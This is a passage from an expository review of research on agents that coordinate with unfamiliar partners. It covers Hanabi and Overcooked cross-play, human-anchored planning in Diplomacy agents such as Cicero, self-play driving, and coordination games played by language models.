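Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques worked on both studies, so the second is better understood as a group improving its own method than as an independent test of the first.

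### Who counts as a stranger?

A high cross-play score can mislead if all the runs of a method learn the same habits, because the agents then do well together without being able to adapt to other partners. Hui and colleagues therefore used two tests in two-player Hanabi.

| Method | With separate runs of the same method | With 40 ordinary self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.0 | 7.7 |
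| Other-play | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 3.8 |
| MEP | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| ScaPT | 20.8 | 16.0 |

Off-belief learning did best on the first test and worst on the second, and Hui and colleagues take this as a sign that it cannot really cooperate with strangers. But ordinary self-play agents rely on private conventions, and off-belief learning did much better than other-play when paired with the network that imitated human players. How well it cooperates therefore depends on its partners.

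ZSC-Eval, a testing toolkit from 2024, trains candidate test partners with extra rewards for particular habits, then selects a set of partners that call for different best responses. This makes it harder for an agent to score well by playing only one way, though the designer still decides which habits to reward.

Networks that imitate people are a cheap substitute for human testers, but they often learn from very little data. Zhang and colleagues tested with networks trained on three to five recorded games per kitchen. An agent's good score with such networks may partly reflect its ability to work around their mistakes.

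### Comparing the human studies

The three human studies each found a different method to be the best at scoring points.

| Study | People | Kitchens | Time steps per game | Highest score | Best ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | 300 | FCP | FCP |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | 2 | 200 | E3T | CEC |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | 200 | CECP | CECP |

These results can't be combined into a single ranking. E3T scored higher than CEC in the second study but was not tested in the third, so nobody has shown that CECP is better with people than the strongest earlier method. FCP also changed between studies. Strouse and colleagues trained one agent to play in all five kitchens, using 32 partners and earlier copies of those partners, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen and report populations of eight. In the original tests,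 FCP scored 14% lower with eight partners than with 32, so the later study may have underestimated it.

All three studies used Overcooked, and people played only short games with each agent, so they had little time to develop habits together or learn what the agent was good at. The results are also weak evidence about tasks in which partners must communicate, like the kitchens in OvercookedV2. A more informative study would train FCP, E3T, CEC and CECP with equal computing power, test them on floor plans that none of them had trained on, and have each person work with the same agent for an hour or more.

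## Using human behaviour as an anchor

Training with varied partners prepares an agent for many conventions, including some that no person follows. When records of human behaviour exist, a designer can use them to steer self-play towards the conventions people follow. Researchers at Meta and their collaborators developed this approach for the board game Diplomacy.

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can *support* the move of another unit, including another player's, so players need allies even though only one can win. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal only through their orders. If nobody wins, the players split one point according to the squares of their supply-centre counts, so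 the average score is always 1/7, or 14.3%.

### DORA

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in one turn, so a network proposes a small number of them and DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among these. DORA also applies the double-oracle idea within a single turn to find good orders that the network did not propose. It changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and adds the best new combination to the set if it improves on the current plan.

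The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version, France against Austria. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before playing 26 games that counted. DORA's average score in those games was 78% after a correction for luck. DORA was still exploitable, since an opponent trained only to beat it won 90.5% of games.

In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one copy of an agent among six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds planning to networks trained on human games.

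| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored above average among the weak DipNet agents, but less than half as much as SearchBot did. It scored below average among six SearchBots. But SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs, so DORA was not simply a bad player.

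The players' scores always add up to one, but the minimax guarantee applies only to games with two opposing sides. With seven players, a policy from one equilibrium can do badly when the other six all follow a different one. Although the game is competitive, players can face the same coordination problem as in the corridor game. Suppose two neighbours want to attack a third. The plan works if either one attacks while the other supports, but if each expects the other to attack, both give support and nobody moves.

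The two DORA runs did badly against each other, which fits this explanation. So do the results of another agent, which started from networks trained on human games and scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs. The starting point seems to influence which equilibrium self-play reaches, and nothing in further training from scratch would push DORA toward the human equilibrium.

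### Maximising score while staying close to human play

An agent trained to imitate people avoids conventions that people don't use, but it often plays weakly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) give an example from chess in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. A network trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999 seems to play clearly below their level except in the fastest games, where people also have little time to plan.

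Their method, *piKL*, combines imitation with planning. They call the imitation network's policy τ the *anchor*. If *Q*(*a*) is the expected score of action *a*, the player chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − λ KL(π, τ).

This is the same kind of penalty that helps self-play settle, but here the reference also determines which conventions the agent follows. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so *Q*(*a*) − λ log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

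π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Each action's probability is therefore proportional to its human frequency times a factor that grows with its score. Suppose action A scores 9 and people choose it 90% of the time, while B scores 10 and people choose it 10% of the time. The odds of A against B are 9 × exp(−1/λ).

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% |
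| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 94% |

In Diplomacy, an action's score depends on what the other players do, so piKL repeats the calculation:

1. Use the imitation network to list up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. Estimate each action's score against the other players' current policies.
3. Apply the formula to every player.
4. Repeat, and use each player's average policy.

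With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much in games with six imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders better than planning without an anchor. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

Planning even improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go, because strong players plan ahead too. The network for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of their moves by itself and 54.3% with a suitably anchored search. When the anchor was too weak, accuracy fell to 52.4%.

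### Diplodocus

The first version of piKL added planning to networks that had learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also used piKL during self-play, producing an agent called Diplodocus. The anchor stayed fixed throughout training, so Diplodocus could learn what a position is worth when the players continue in a strong but roughly human way.

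People differ in how closely they follow common habits, so Diplodocus models each player's λ as coming from a range of values. With a λ of 0.1, raising an action's expected score by one percentage point multiplies its odds by about 1.1, while with a λ of 0.0001 the same increase makes the action almost certain. Diplodocus models other players with values across this range but uses 0.0001 for its own choices after the first turn.

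The researchers organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, along with DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to play a best response to pure imitation. Each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Average score, with standard error | Elo rank among 43 players with at least five games |
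|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

This result with people confirms what earlier tests with human-like agents had suggested about DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues warn, however, that the tournament does not clearly show whether Diplodocus or BRBot is stronger, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. In a larger test among computer players, Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot 18%, but five of the eight other agents planned with versions of piKL, so the test may have favoured Diplodocus.

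Bakhtin and colleagues argue that an agent trained to best respond to a model imitating human play learns a strategy that depends on blunders people rarely make. An agent that started from human play but then trained without the anchor drifted away from human moves as self-play continued, and scored only 15% in the same computer test.

Three Diplomacy experts also judged the agents' tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, though one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". Their comments on DORA help explain its results. One noted that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Another noted that it seemed not to account for vindictiveness, which the copies of itself it trained against probably did not show.

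### Cicero and negotiation

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nothing binds them to their promises. An agent trained only with its own copies could invent a private language, so it also needs human data to be able to talk to people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), introduced Cicero, which combines anchored planning with a language model trained on messages from 40,408 online games. It works as follows:

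1. Predict what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. Choose an action for Cicero, and an action that the other player might plausibly take and that would help Cicero.
3. Have the language model write a message that fits this pair of actions.
4. Discard messages that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.
5. Update the plan whenever Cicero sends or receives a message.

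Dialogue therefore changes the anchor, because the imitation network predicts different moves after different conversations. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to stop fighting England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and moves its own forces back. If England refuses angrily, Cicero predicts an attack and maintains its defences. Planning also keeps Cicero from relying on every message it receives. When England asks it to leave two important positions undefended, Cicero withdraws a fleet but keeps its armies in place.

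Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people who did not know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These results can't be compared directly with Diplodocus's 27%, because the games and opponents were different. The league also didn't include a silent version of Cicero, so the results don't show how much the dialogue added to its score.

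Cicero's messages improved when they were linked to its plans. In a separate test, experts judged 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that knew the board position but not the plan. Cicero still made mistakes in conversation, and the five-minute turns may have helped hide them. It also considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it might build or damage trust over a whole game.

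### Other ways to use human data

Carroll and colleagues used their human model for Overcooked as a training partner, not an anchor. Later methods try to produce a wider range of human-like partners. *Hidden-utility self-play* (2023) assumes that people care about things that earn no points in the game. One cook might like handling plates, for instance, and another might avoid the pot. The designer gives each training partner its own hidden reward for such habits, then trains a cooperator with all of them. This method needs no recordings of human play, but it covers only habits that the designer's list of rewards can express.

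GAMMA (2024) instead trains a generative model on recorded games. The model summarises a partner's style as a short list of numbers, and changing those numbers produces new partners. The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both, so a small set of human games can guide which partners the cooperator meets most often.

In Hanabi, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025) tests how well agents can coordinate with people when they have little human data to learn from. Its organisers trained stand-ins for human players on a large collection of games, but released only about 3,000 games to entrants. They run the stand-ins on their own server so that entrants can't train against them. Using stand-ins makes the test easy to repeat, though an agent that works well with them may still have trouble with real people.

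### Driving without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human data, even though driving seems to need it because cars must coordinate with strangers. The policy learned from 1.6 billion km of simulated self-play. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one eight-processor machine. The policy achieved the best results to date on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and one based on recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo. According to the paper, the previous records belonged to agents trained specifically for each benchmark. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

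This may be possible in traffic because drivers can see where other cars are going and adjust many times a second, and because braking often turns a possible crash into a delay when two drivers misunderstand each other. In Diplomacy, by contrast, players commit to a whole turn before they see anyone else's orders.

Training can also include human conventions without using recordings of people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes rewards modelled on GIGAFLOW's, which include points for following the direction of the lane and penalties for crossing red lights. Unlike the walkers in the corridor, a driving agent therefore doesn't have to guess which side people use.

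GIGAFLOW also varies its drivers by giving the same network different reward weights, so that some put avoiding collisions above all else and others take more risks. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) suggests that this variety matters, reporting that without it, even 100 billion steps of self-play did not close the performance gap between driving among copies and among cars that follow a different traffic model.

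#### What recorded traffic does not test

A recorded driver cannot react to the car under test. Sisask and colleagues ran the Waymo-based benchmark with other cars that instead follow a simple formula for keeping their distance. With either kind of traffic, the benchmark can show that a policy avoids collisions, but not whether people would understand its intentions or how they would respond to an unusual manoeuvre. The figure of 17.5 years is even weaker evidence about people, because it comes from self-play.

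*SHRED* (2026) points out that GIGAFLOW's simulated pedestrians and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars, so the policy never trained with road users that move in fundamentally different ways.

Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on real roads. Their networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on the three CARLA driving tests, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. The networks were about a tenth of the size of GIGAFLOW's and had not trained on CARLA's maps, so the gap does not refute the earlier results. But their detailed tests show what self-play can miss.

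In 63 test scenes, two cars driven by copies of the same agent approached a junction where the car on the side road was supposed to give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the line that marks who must yield changed the outcome in only one scene. The copies had learned to coordinate with each other without learning the human rule, which leads a driver on the main road to expect the other car to wait.

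The reward did not penalise crossing these lines, because the researchers wanted cars to stop only when they needed to yield. They have not yet found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded properly. The policy also sometimes got stuck when overtaking, when it and an oncoming car both braked and then neither moved out of the way.

### Driving with a human anchor

Human data can supply rules that are hard to write as rewards. *Human-regularised PPO* penalises agents for departing from a policy that imitates recorded drivers, much as piKL does. *SPACeR* (2025) instead rewards agents for driving in ways that are likely under a large model of human traffic. The paper argues that policies which only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues,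 2026) also combines self-play with human data, and Sisask and colleagues suggest this approach for teaching cars to yield.

*TerraZero* (2026) argues the opposite, that imitation penalties keep self-play from exploring beyond the situations in an agent's recordings. This matters most in rare emergencies, where there may be few human examples to follow. Each approach could therefore be better in different situations. To compare them fairly, researchers could put both kinds of agent in a driving simulator with people driving the other cars, and measure how often those people brake suddenly or misjudge who will go first.

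### What anchoring costs

An anchor preserves bad habits as well as useful conventions. Suppose we add an action C to the earlier example. It scores 12, but only one person in 1,000 would choose it. The agent plays C about 2% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99% of the time with λ = 0.2. But if the imitation network gives C a probability of zero, or leaves it off the list of candidates, the agent will never play C, whatever the value of λ.

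Cicero reduces this problem by using a smaller λ for its own moves than for its predictions of other players' moves, so it can depart from a common human move that is clearly bad. This works only if its score estimates are accurate. The agent may act on errors in those estimates if λ is too small, and it repeats human mistakes if λ is too large.

How the agent acts also depends on whose behaviour the designer recorded. Cicero's data came from one website, and players elsewhere may have different customs. A model of drivers in one city may mispredict when drivers in another will yield. A designer may also not want to copy everything a group does. Diplomacy players often lie, so Cicero's designers trained the model that links messages to planned moves only on exchanges that seemed truthful.

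In two-player zero-sum games, an agent can play safely without human conventions, and an anchor can keep it away from equilibrium. Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL's average policies approach an approximate equilibrium in these games, with an error bound that grows with λ. DORA beat top players in two-player Diplomacy without an anchor. Human data become more valuable when the agent depends on people's cooperation, because even a poor human convention can be the best one to follow if everyone else follows it.

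## Self-play and coordination in language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started with random weights and had to learn even the simplest moves by trial and error. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts with many human strategies and conventions. It can also adapt during a conversation without any change to its weights, because each response depends on the text so far. The small networks with memory that learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma adapted in a similar way. A language model also writes text, so one response can contain reasoning, a message to the other player and a move in the game.

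### When self-play changes the language

A model that starts from human language can drift away from it during self-play. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained two agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiations, then practised with each other using reinforcement learning. When both agents kept learning, their messages moved away from normal English.

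Researchers call this *language drift*. The reward depended only on the deal, so odd wording was not penalized as long as the other agent responded well to it. The agents developed a private convention, as the self-play agents did in Hanabi. Lewis and colleagues prevented this by freezing one of the two agents and regularly giving the other further training in imitating people. Later projects often use a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original way of writing.

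### Self-play on simple text games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used self-play for a different purpose. They wanted to find out whether competing at simple games would make a language model better at reasoning in general. They chose three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a negotiation in which players trade resources. Training works like this:

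1. Pick one of the games.
2. Put the same model in both seats, with instructions that say which role it is playing.
3. On each turn, have the model write out its reasoning and then a move. The game program uses only the move.
4. At the end, give the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw.
5. Compare each result with the average for that game and role, and update the model on everything it wrote in both roles.

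*Stratagem* (2026) builds its own training method on the same loop.

#### A baseline for each role

The comparison in step 5 matters because the two roles are rarely equal. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, the first player has an advantage. For each game *G* and role *p*, the researchers keep a running average *b* of the results *R*:

*b*(*G*, *p*) ← 0.95 *b*(*G*, *p*) + 0.05 *R*.

The learning signal is *R* − *b*(*G*, *p*), the reward minus the average reward for player *p* in game *G*. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 gives a signal of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, whose win is less expected. A single average across both roles would not help, because it is always zero in a zero-sum game.

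Without these baselines, the updates were very noisy, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its maths score fell from 35% to 12%. This resembles the drift of 2017, since the reward again depended only on the result and not on what the model wrote along the way. The baselines were an important safeguard because Liu and colleagues did not use a KL penalty.

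#### Gains on reasoning tests

The researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions in maths, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores, with model sizes in billions of weights (B).

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
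| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are "base" models, which have had little or no training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with more of that training gained 2 points or less. Self-play may therefore have mostly brought out abilities the base models already had. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that some models get better at maths even when the training rewards are spurious.

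Liu and colleagues tested this possibility by training a model against an opponent that moved at random. The model's rewards then had little to do with how well it played, and its performance collapsed. For training to help, the rewards therefore had to depend on good play, although the underlying skills could still have come from pretraining.

Models that trained against a fixed language model improved at first and then levelled off. One of them won none of its games against its fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, early in training and 62.5% near the end. The self-play model always won 50% to 52% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first model was exploiting its opponent while the second kept learning. But real improvement would also raise the win rate against a fixed opponent, and a policy that cycles through the same strategies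 can keep winning half its games against recent versions of itself. Training against fixed opponents also produced smaller gains on reasoning tests, which is better evidence against that method.

Self-play also improved game performance only modestly compared with ordinary training. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won 59.5% on average, while an instruction-tuned model without self-play training won 57.6%.

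#### Does it work with more games?

Three games offer little variety, so *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write 26 more. The code that assigns rewards and hides information is fixed, and the model fills in the rules. A second model writes its own version from the same description, and the researchers discard the game if the two versions ever produce different results.

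With hundreds of variants, the model plays each one too rarely for a running average to be reliable. Li and colleagues therefore calculate the baseline from both the results of the current batch and a prediction based on similar games. If the model plays a variant five times in a batch, the baseline for each game is halfway between the prediction and the average of the other four results.

Their tests of Qwen3-4B-Base are also a partial check on SPIRAL by a separate group. They first trained the model to imitate a larger one, then continued with self-play, and averaged the scores over 13 reasoning tests.

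| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating it on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating it on the expanded set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation accounts for 17 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for 2.4. Imitation also worked only slightly better with games than with other reasoning problems. In the SPIRAL experiments, by contrast, self-play helped this model almost twice as much as imitation did. The tests differ, and a model that has already learned from a stronger one has less to gain from self-play. Still, when a stronger model is available, imitation appears to be the larger source of improvement.

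#### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also make models safer. An attacker looks for requests that lead to a harmful answer, and a defender learns to respond safely. As in games, the attacker can keep improving along with the defender. Yu and colleagues place such methods in a broader family in which two agents with cooperative or opposing goals train each other.

Like KataGo, a language model that learns to resist one attacker may still fail against a new one, so a fair test needs attackers it did not train against.

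### Nine small coordination games

Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner differs from competing against a copy of oneself. Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models can cooperate without any training for the task. They used two kinds of agent. A *text agent* reads the rules and what has happened so far, then chooses one move at a time. A *code agent* reads the rules once and writes a program that can play either role. The researchers told the agents that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them.

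The table shows average scores for code agents based on five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Each game has its own scale.

| Game | The problem | Program with its own copy | With another program by the same model | With a program by a different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Choose a safe option over an arbitrary signal | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
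| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Agree on signals over ten rounds | 96 | 76 | 25 |
| The same with permuted signals | Do so when the sender cannot see the signal it sends | 73 | 55 | 51 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Find the single best code for a hidden card | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between two equally good codes and a safe option | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | −185 | −86 | −147 |
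| Narrow Tunnel | Swap places through a gap that fits one | −11 | −24 | −22 |
| Matrix Game | Pick matching entries in a large table | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers that each player sees numbered differently | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In seven of the nine games, programs scored lower with a different model's program than with a copy of themselves. The exceptions are Brittle Bridge and Permuted Levers, where many programs did badly even with a copy of themselves. The middle column is the least certain because it uses only three pairs of programs per model.

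The text agents GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also often failed in seven of the nine games when they played with copies of themselves. In Cat and Dog, 53% of games between two Grok agents ended with a score of zero or less.

#### What is a "natural" signal?

In Cat and Dog, the safe choice is to remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 points, because a stranger may misread the light. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat, which worked well when it played with a copy of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that the choice was arbitrary and then justified it anyway, while GPT-5.2 decided that "on" naturally meant dog.

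The code agents often tried to settle such questions by alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", which suggests that "off" means cat. But some agents put "on" first and reached the opposite answer. Even a shared rule for alphabetical order would fail across languages, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Other agents sent signals that carried no information. Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option almost every time.

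The researchers then told the text agents that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural signal could now use it to earn 10 points. GPT-5.2 instead acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, though it had none. It removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and in the rest it turned the light on for both animals.

#### When words help and when they get in the way

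The meaning of words can also help models coordinate. Tiny Hanabi Fixed has two equally good conventions for signalling a card, and a method like other-play would settle for the safe option, worth 8. The code agents averaged 9.5 with strangers because most of them matched the cards to the actions in alphabetical order. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the best convention uses the opposite order, so some agents chose the alphabetical convention and others the better one, and scores fell.

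In another game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward than the rest, and a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Players could coordinate by choosing either one. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs.

Text agents did best in a game where one player hints at a card by showing another card. They matched earlier human results, often using the same kinds of inference as people. Code agents did poorly because they relied on the cards' positions or alphabetical order.

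#### Does more reasoning help?

Hayler and colleagues varied how much the text agents could reason before acting in Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low effort to 0.9 with high effort, apparently because it more often assumed a convention that did not exist when it reasoned longer. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower with more effort, but the difference was within the margin of error.

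For three newer models, the researchers measured how often the first player removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More effort clearly helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. But GPT-5.6 Sol made the safe choice much less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.2, despite being a stronger model overall, so progress on other tasks doesn't reliably carry over to this one.

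### Shared written principles

Independent developers could agree on a short text to include in their agents' instructions. Hayler and colleagues call this text a *coordination-friendly definition*. In their first version, the agent is told to avoid any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention, and to check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one in the plan and whether two identical players could swap roles. This resembles other-play expressed in words, except that the model has to find the symmetries itself.

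With these principles, text agents always chose the safe option in Cat and Dog. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Showing agents examples of good coordination in other games worked less well, although that comparison used only five games per pair.

The principles can also make agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, players have ten rounds to establish a signal. Pairs of Grok agents averaged 96 points out of 100 without the principles but scored 50 with them, because they took the safe 5 points in every round. On the bridge, Grok agents sometimes waited for each other to go first.

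Code agents benefited less. Their average score with programs written by other models rose from −0.5 to 4.5 in Cat and Dog. But it fell from 9.5 to 7.1 in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, because the principles discouraged the alphabetical code that had worked there.

The researchers also had one language model repeatedly rewrite the principles and keep versions that improved another model's cross-play scores in two of the games. The result was a one-sentence instruction to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. This version helped Grok's text agents more than the handwritten one did, and brought modest gains for code agents from different models. Neither version improved text agents' scores in a small form of Hanabi.

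### Copies of one model

Several agents in a system often run the same model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in single-round games without communication. They first told each model that the other players were also running that model.

They scored each group by its total payoff *a*. If *N* is the total in the worst equilibrium where all players follow the same policy, and *O* is the best possible total, the score is

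(*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*)

when *a* is at least *N*. A similar formula gives negative scores down to −1 for worse results.

In one of their examples, two players want to match but prefer different options. If both choose A, they get 3 and 2 points, for a total of 5. If they randomise as in the mixed equilibrium, they average 1.2 each, or 2.4 in total. Two copies that both choose A therefore get the top score of 1. But both choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium, so "beating Nash" here means finding a better equilibrium than the baseline.

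In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best total in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna also did well. Eleven smaller models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, usually scored above zero but much lower than these two. Several did very badly, scoring below −0.5, in games where the players had to choose different actions. These games are hard for copies that reason alike because they tend to make the same choice.

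The researchers then put four to six copies into two teams. With two actions to choose from, most models scored below the baseline in several types of game. With three actions, nearly all of them scored below it in almost every type. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that in team games an agent has to predict how several teammates will divide among the actions. But they left the two strongest models out of these games because of the cost, so the results do not show whether those models would decline too.

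### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hayler and colleagues found that leading models often fail to coordinate in simple games, while Sinishaw and colleagues found that they come close to the best possible result. Much of the difference comes from how the studies define success. Gemini 3 Pro's habit of using "on" for cat looks excellent when its partner is a copy of itself but poor when its partner is GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues were mainly interested in pairs of different models, and they compared scores with a safe option that needs no convention. Sinishaw and colleagues tested only copies and compared scores with the worst symmetric equilibrium.

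The tasks also differ. Two copies can match by both picking the option that stands out most in a table. In Cat and Dog, one copy has to choose a signal and the other has to interpret it, so a shared preference for turning on the light does not help.

It is also unclear whether knowing about the copy helped. Sinishaw and colleagues gave every model this information, so they could not compare results with and without it. Hayler and colleagues made that comparison in Cat and Dog and found that the information made play worse. But the two studies used different models, and the effect may depend on the game.

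#### Training together and reading the same texts

Agents can coordinate because they trained together or because they learned the same habits separately. The self-play agents in Hanabi could rely only on conventions from their own training run. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, language models from different companies coordinated without having practised together, probably because alphabetical order is common in the human writing they all learned from.

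Even having the same weights did not guarantee that two copies of a model would settle on a stable convention. In Cat and Dog, separate programs written by Gemini 3 Pro always worked together and averaged 10 points, while separate programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5.

Further self-play could strengthen the conventions a language model has learned from people, or replace them with new ones that unfamiliar partners do not share. The SPIRAL experiments do not settle this, because all their training games were competitive. To find out, researchers could train several copies of one model separately on cooperative games and measure, before and after training, how well each scores when paired with itself and with the others. If scores with itself rose while scores with the others fell, self-play would be replacing the conventions learned from people.
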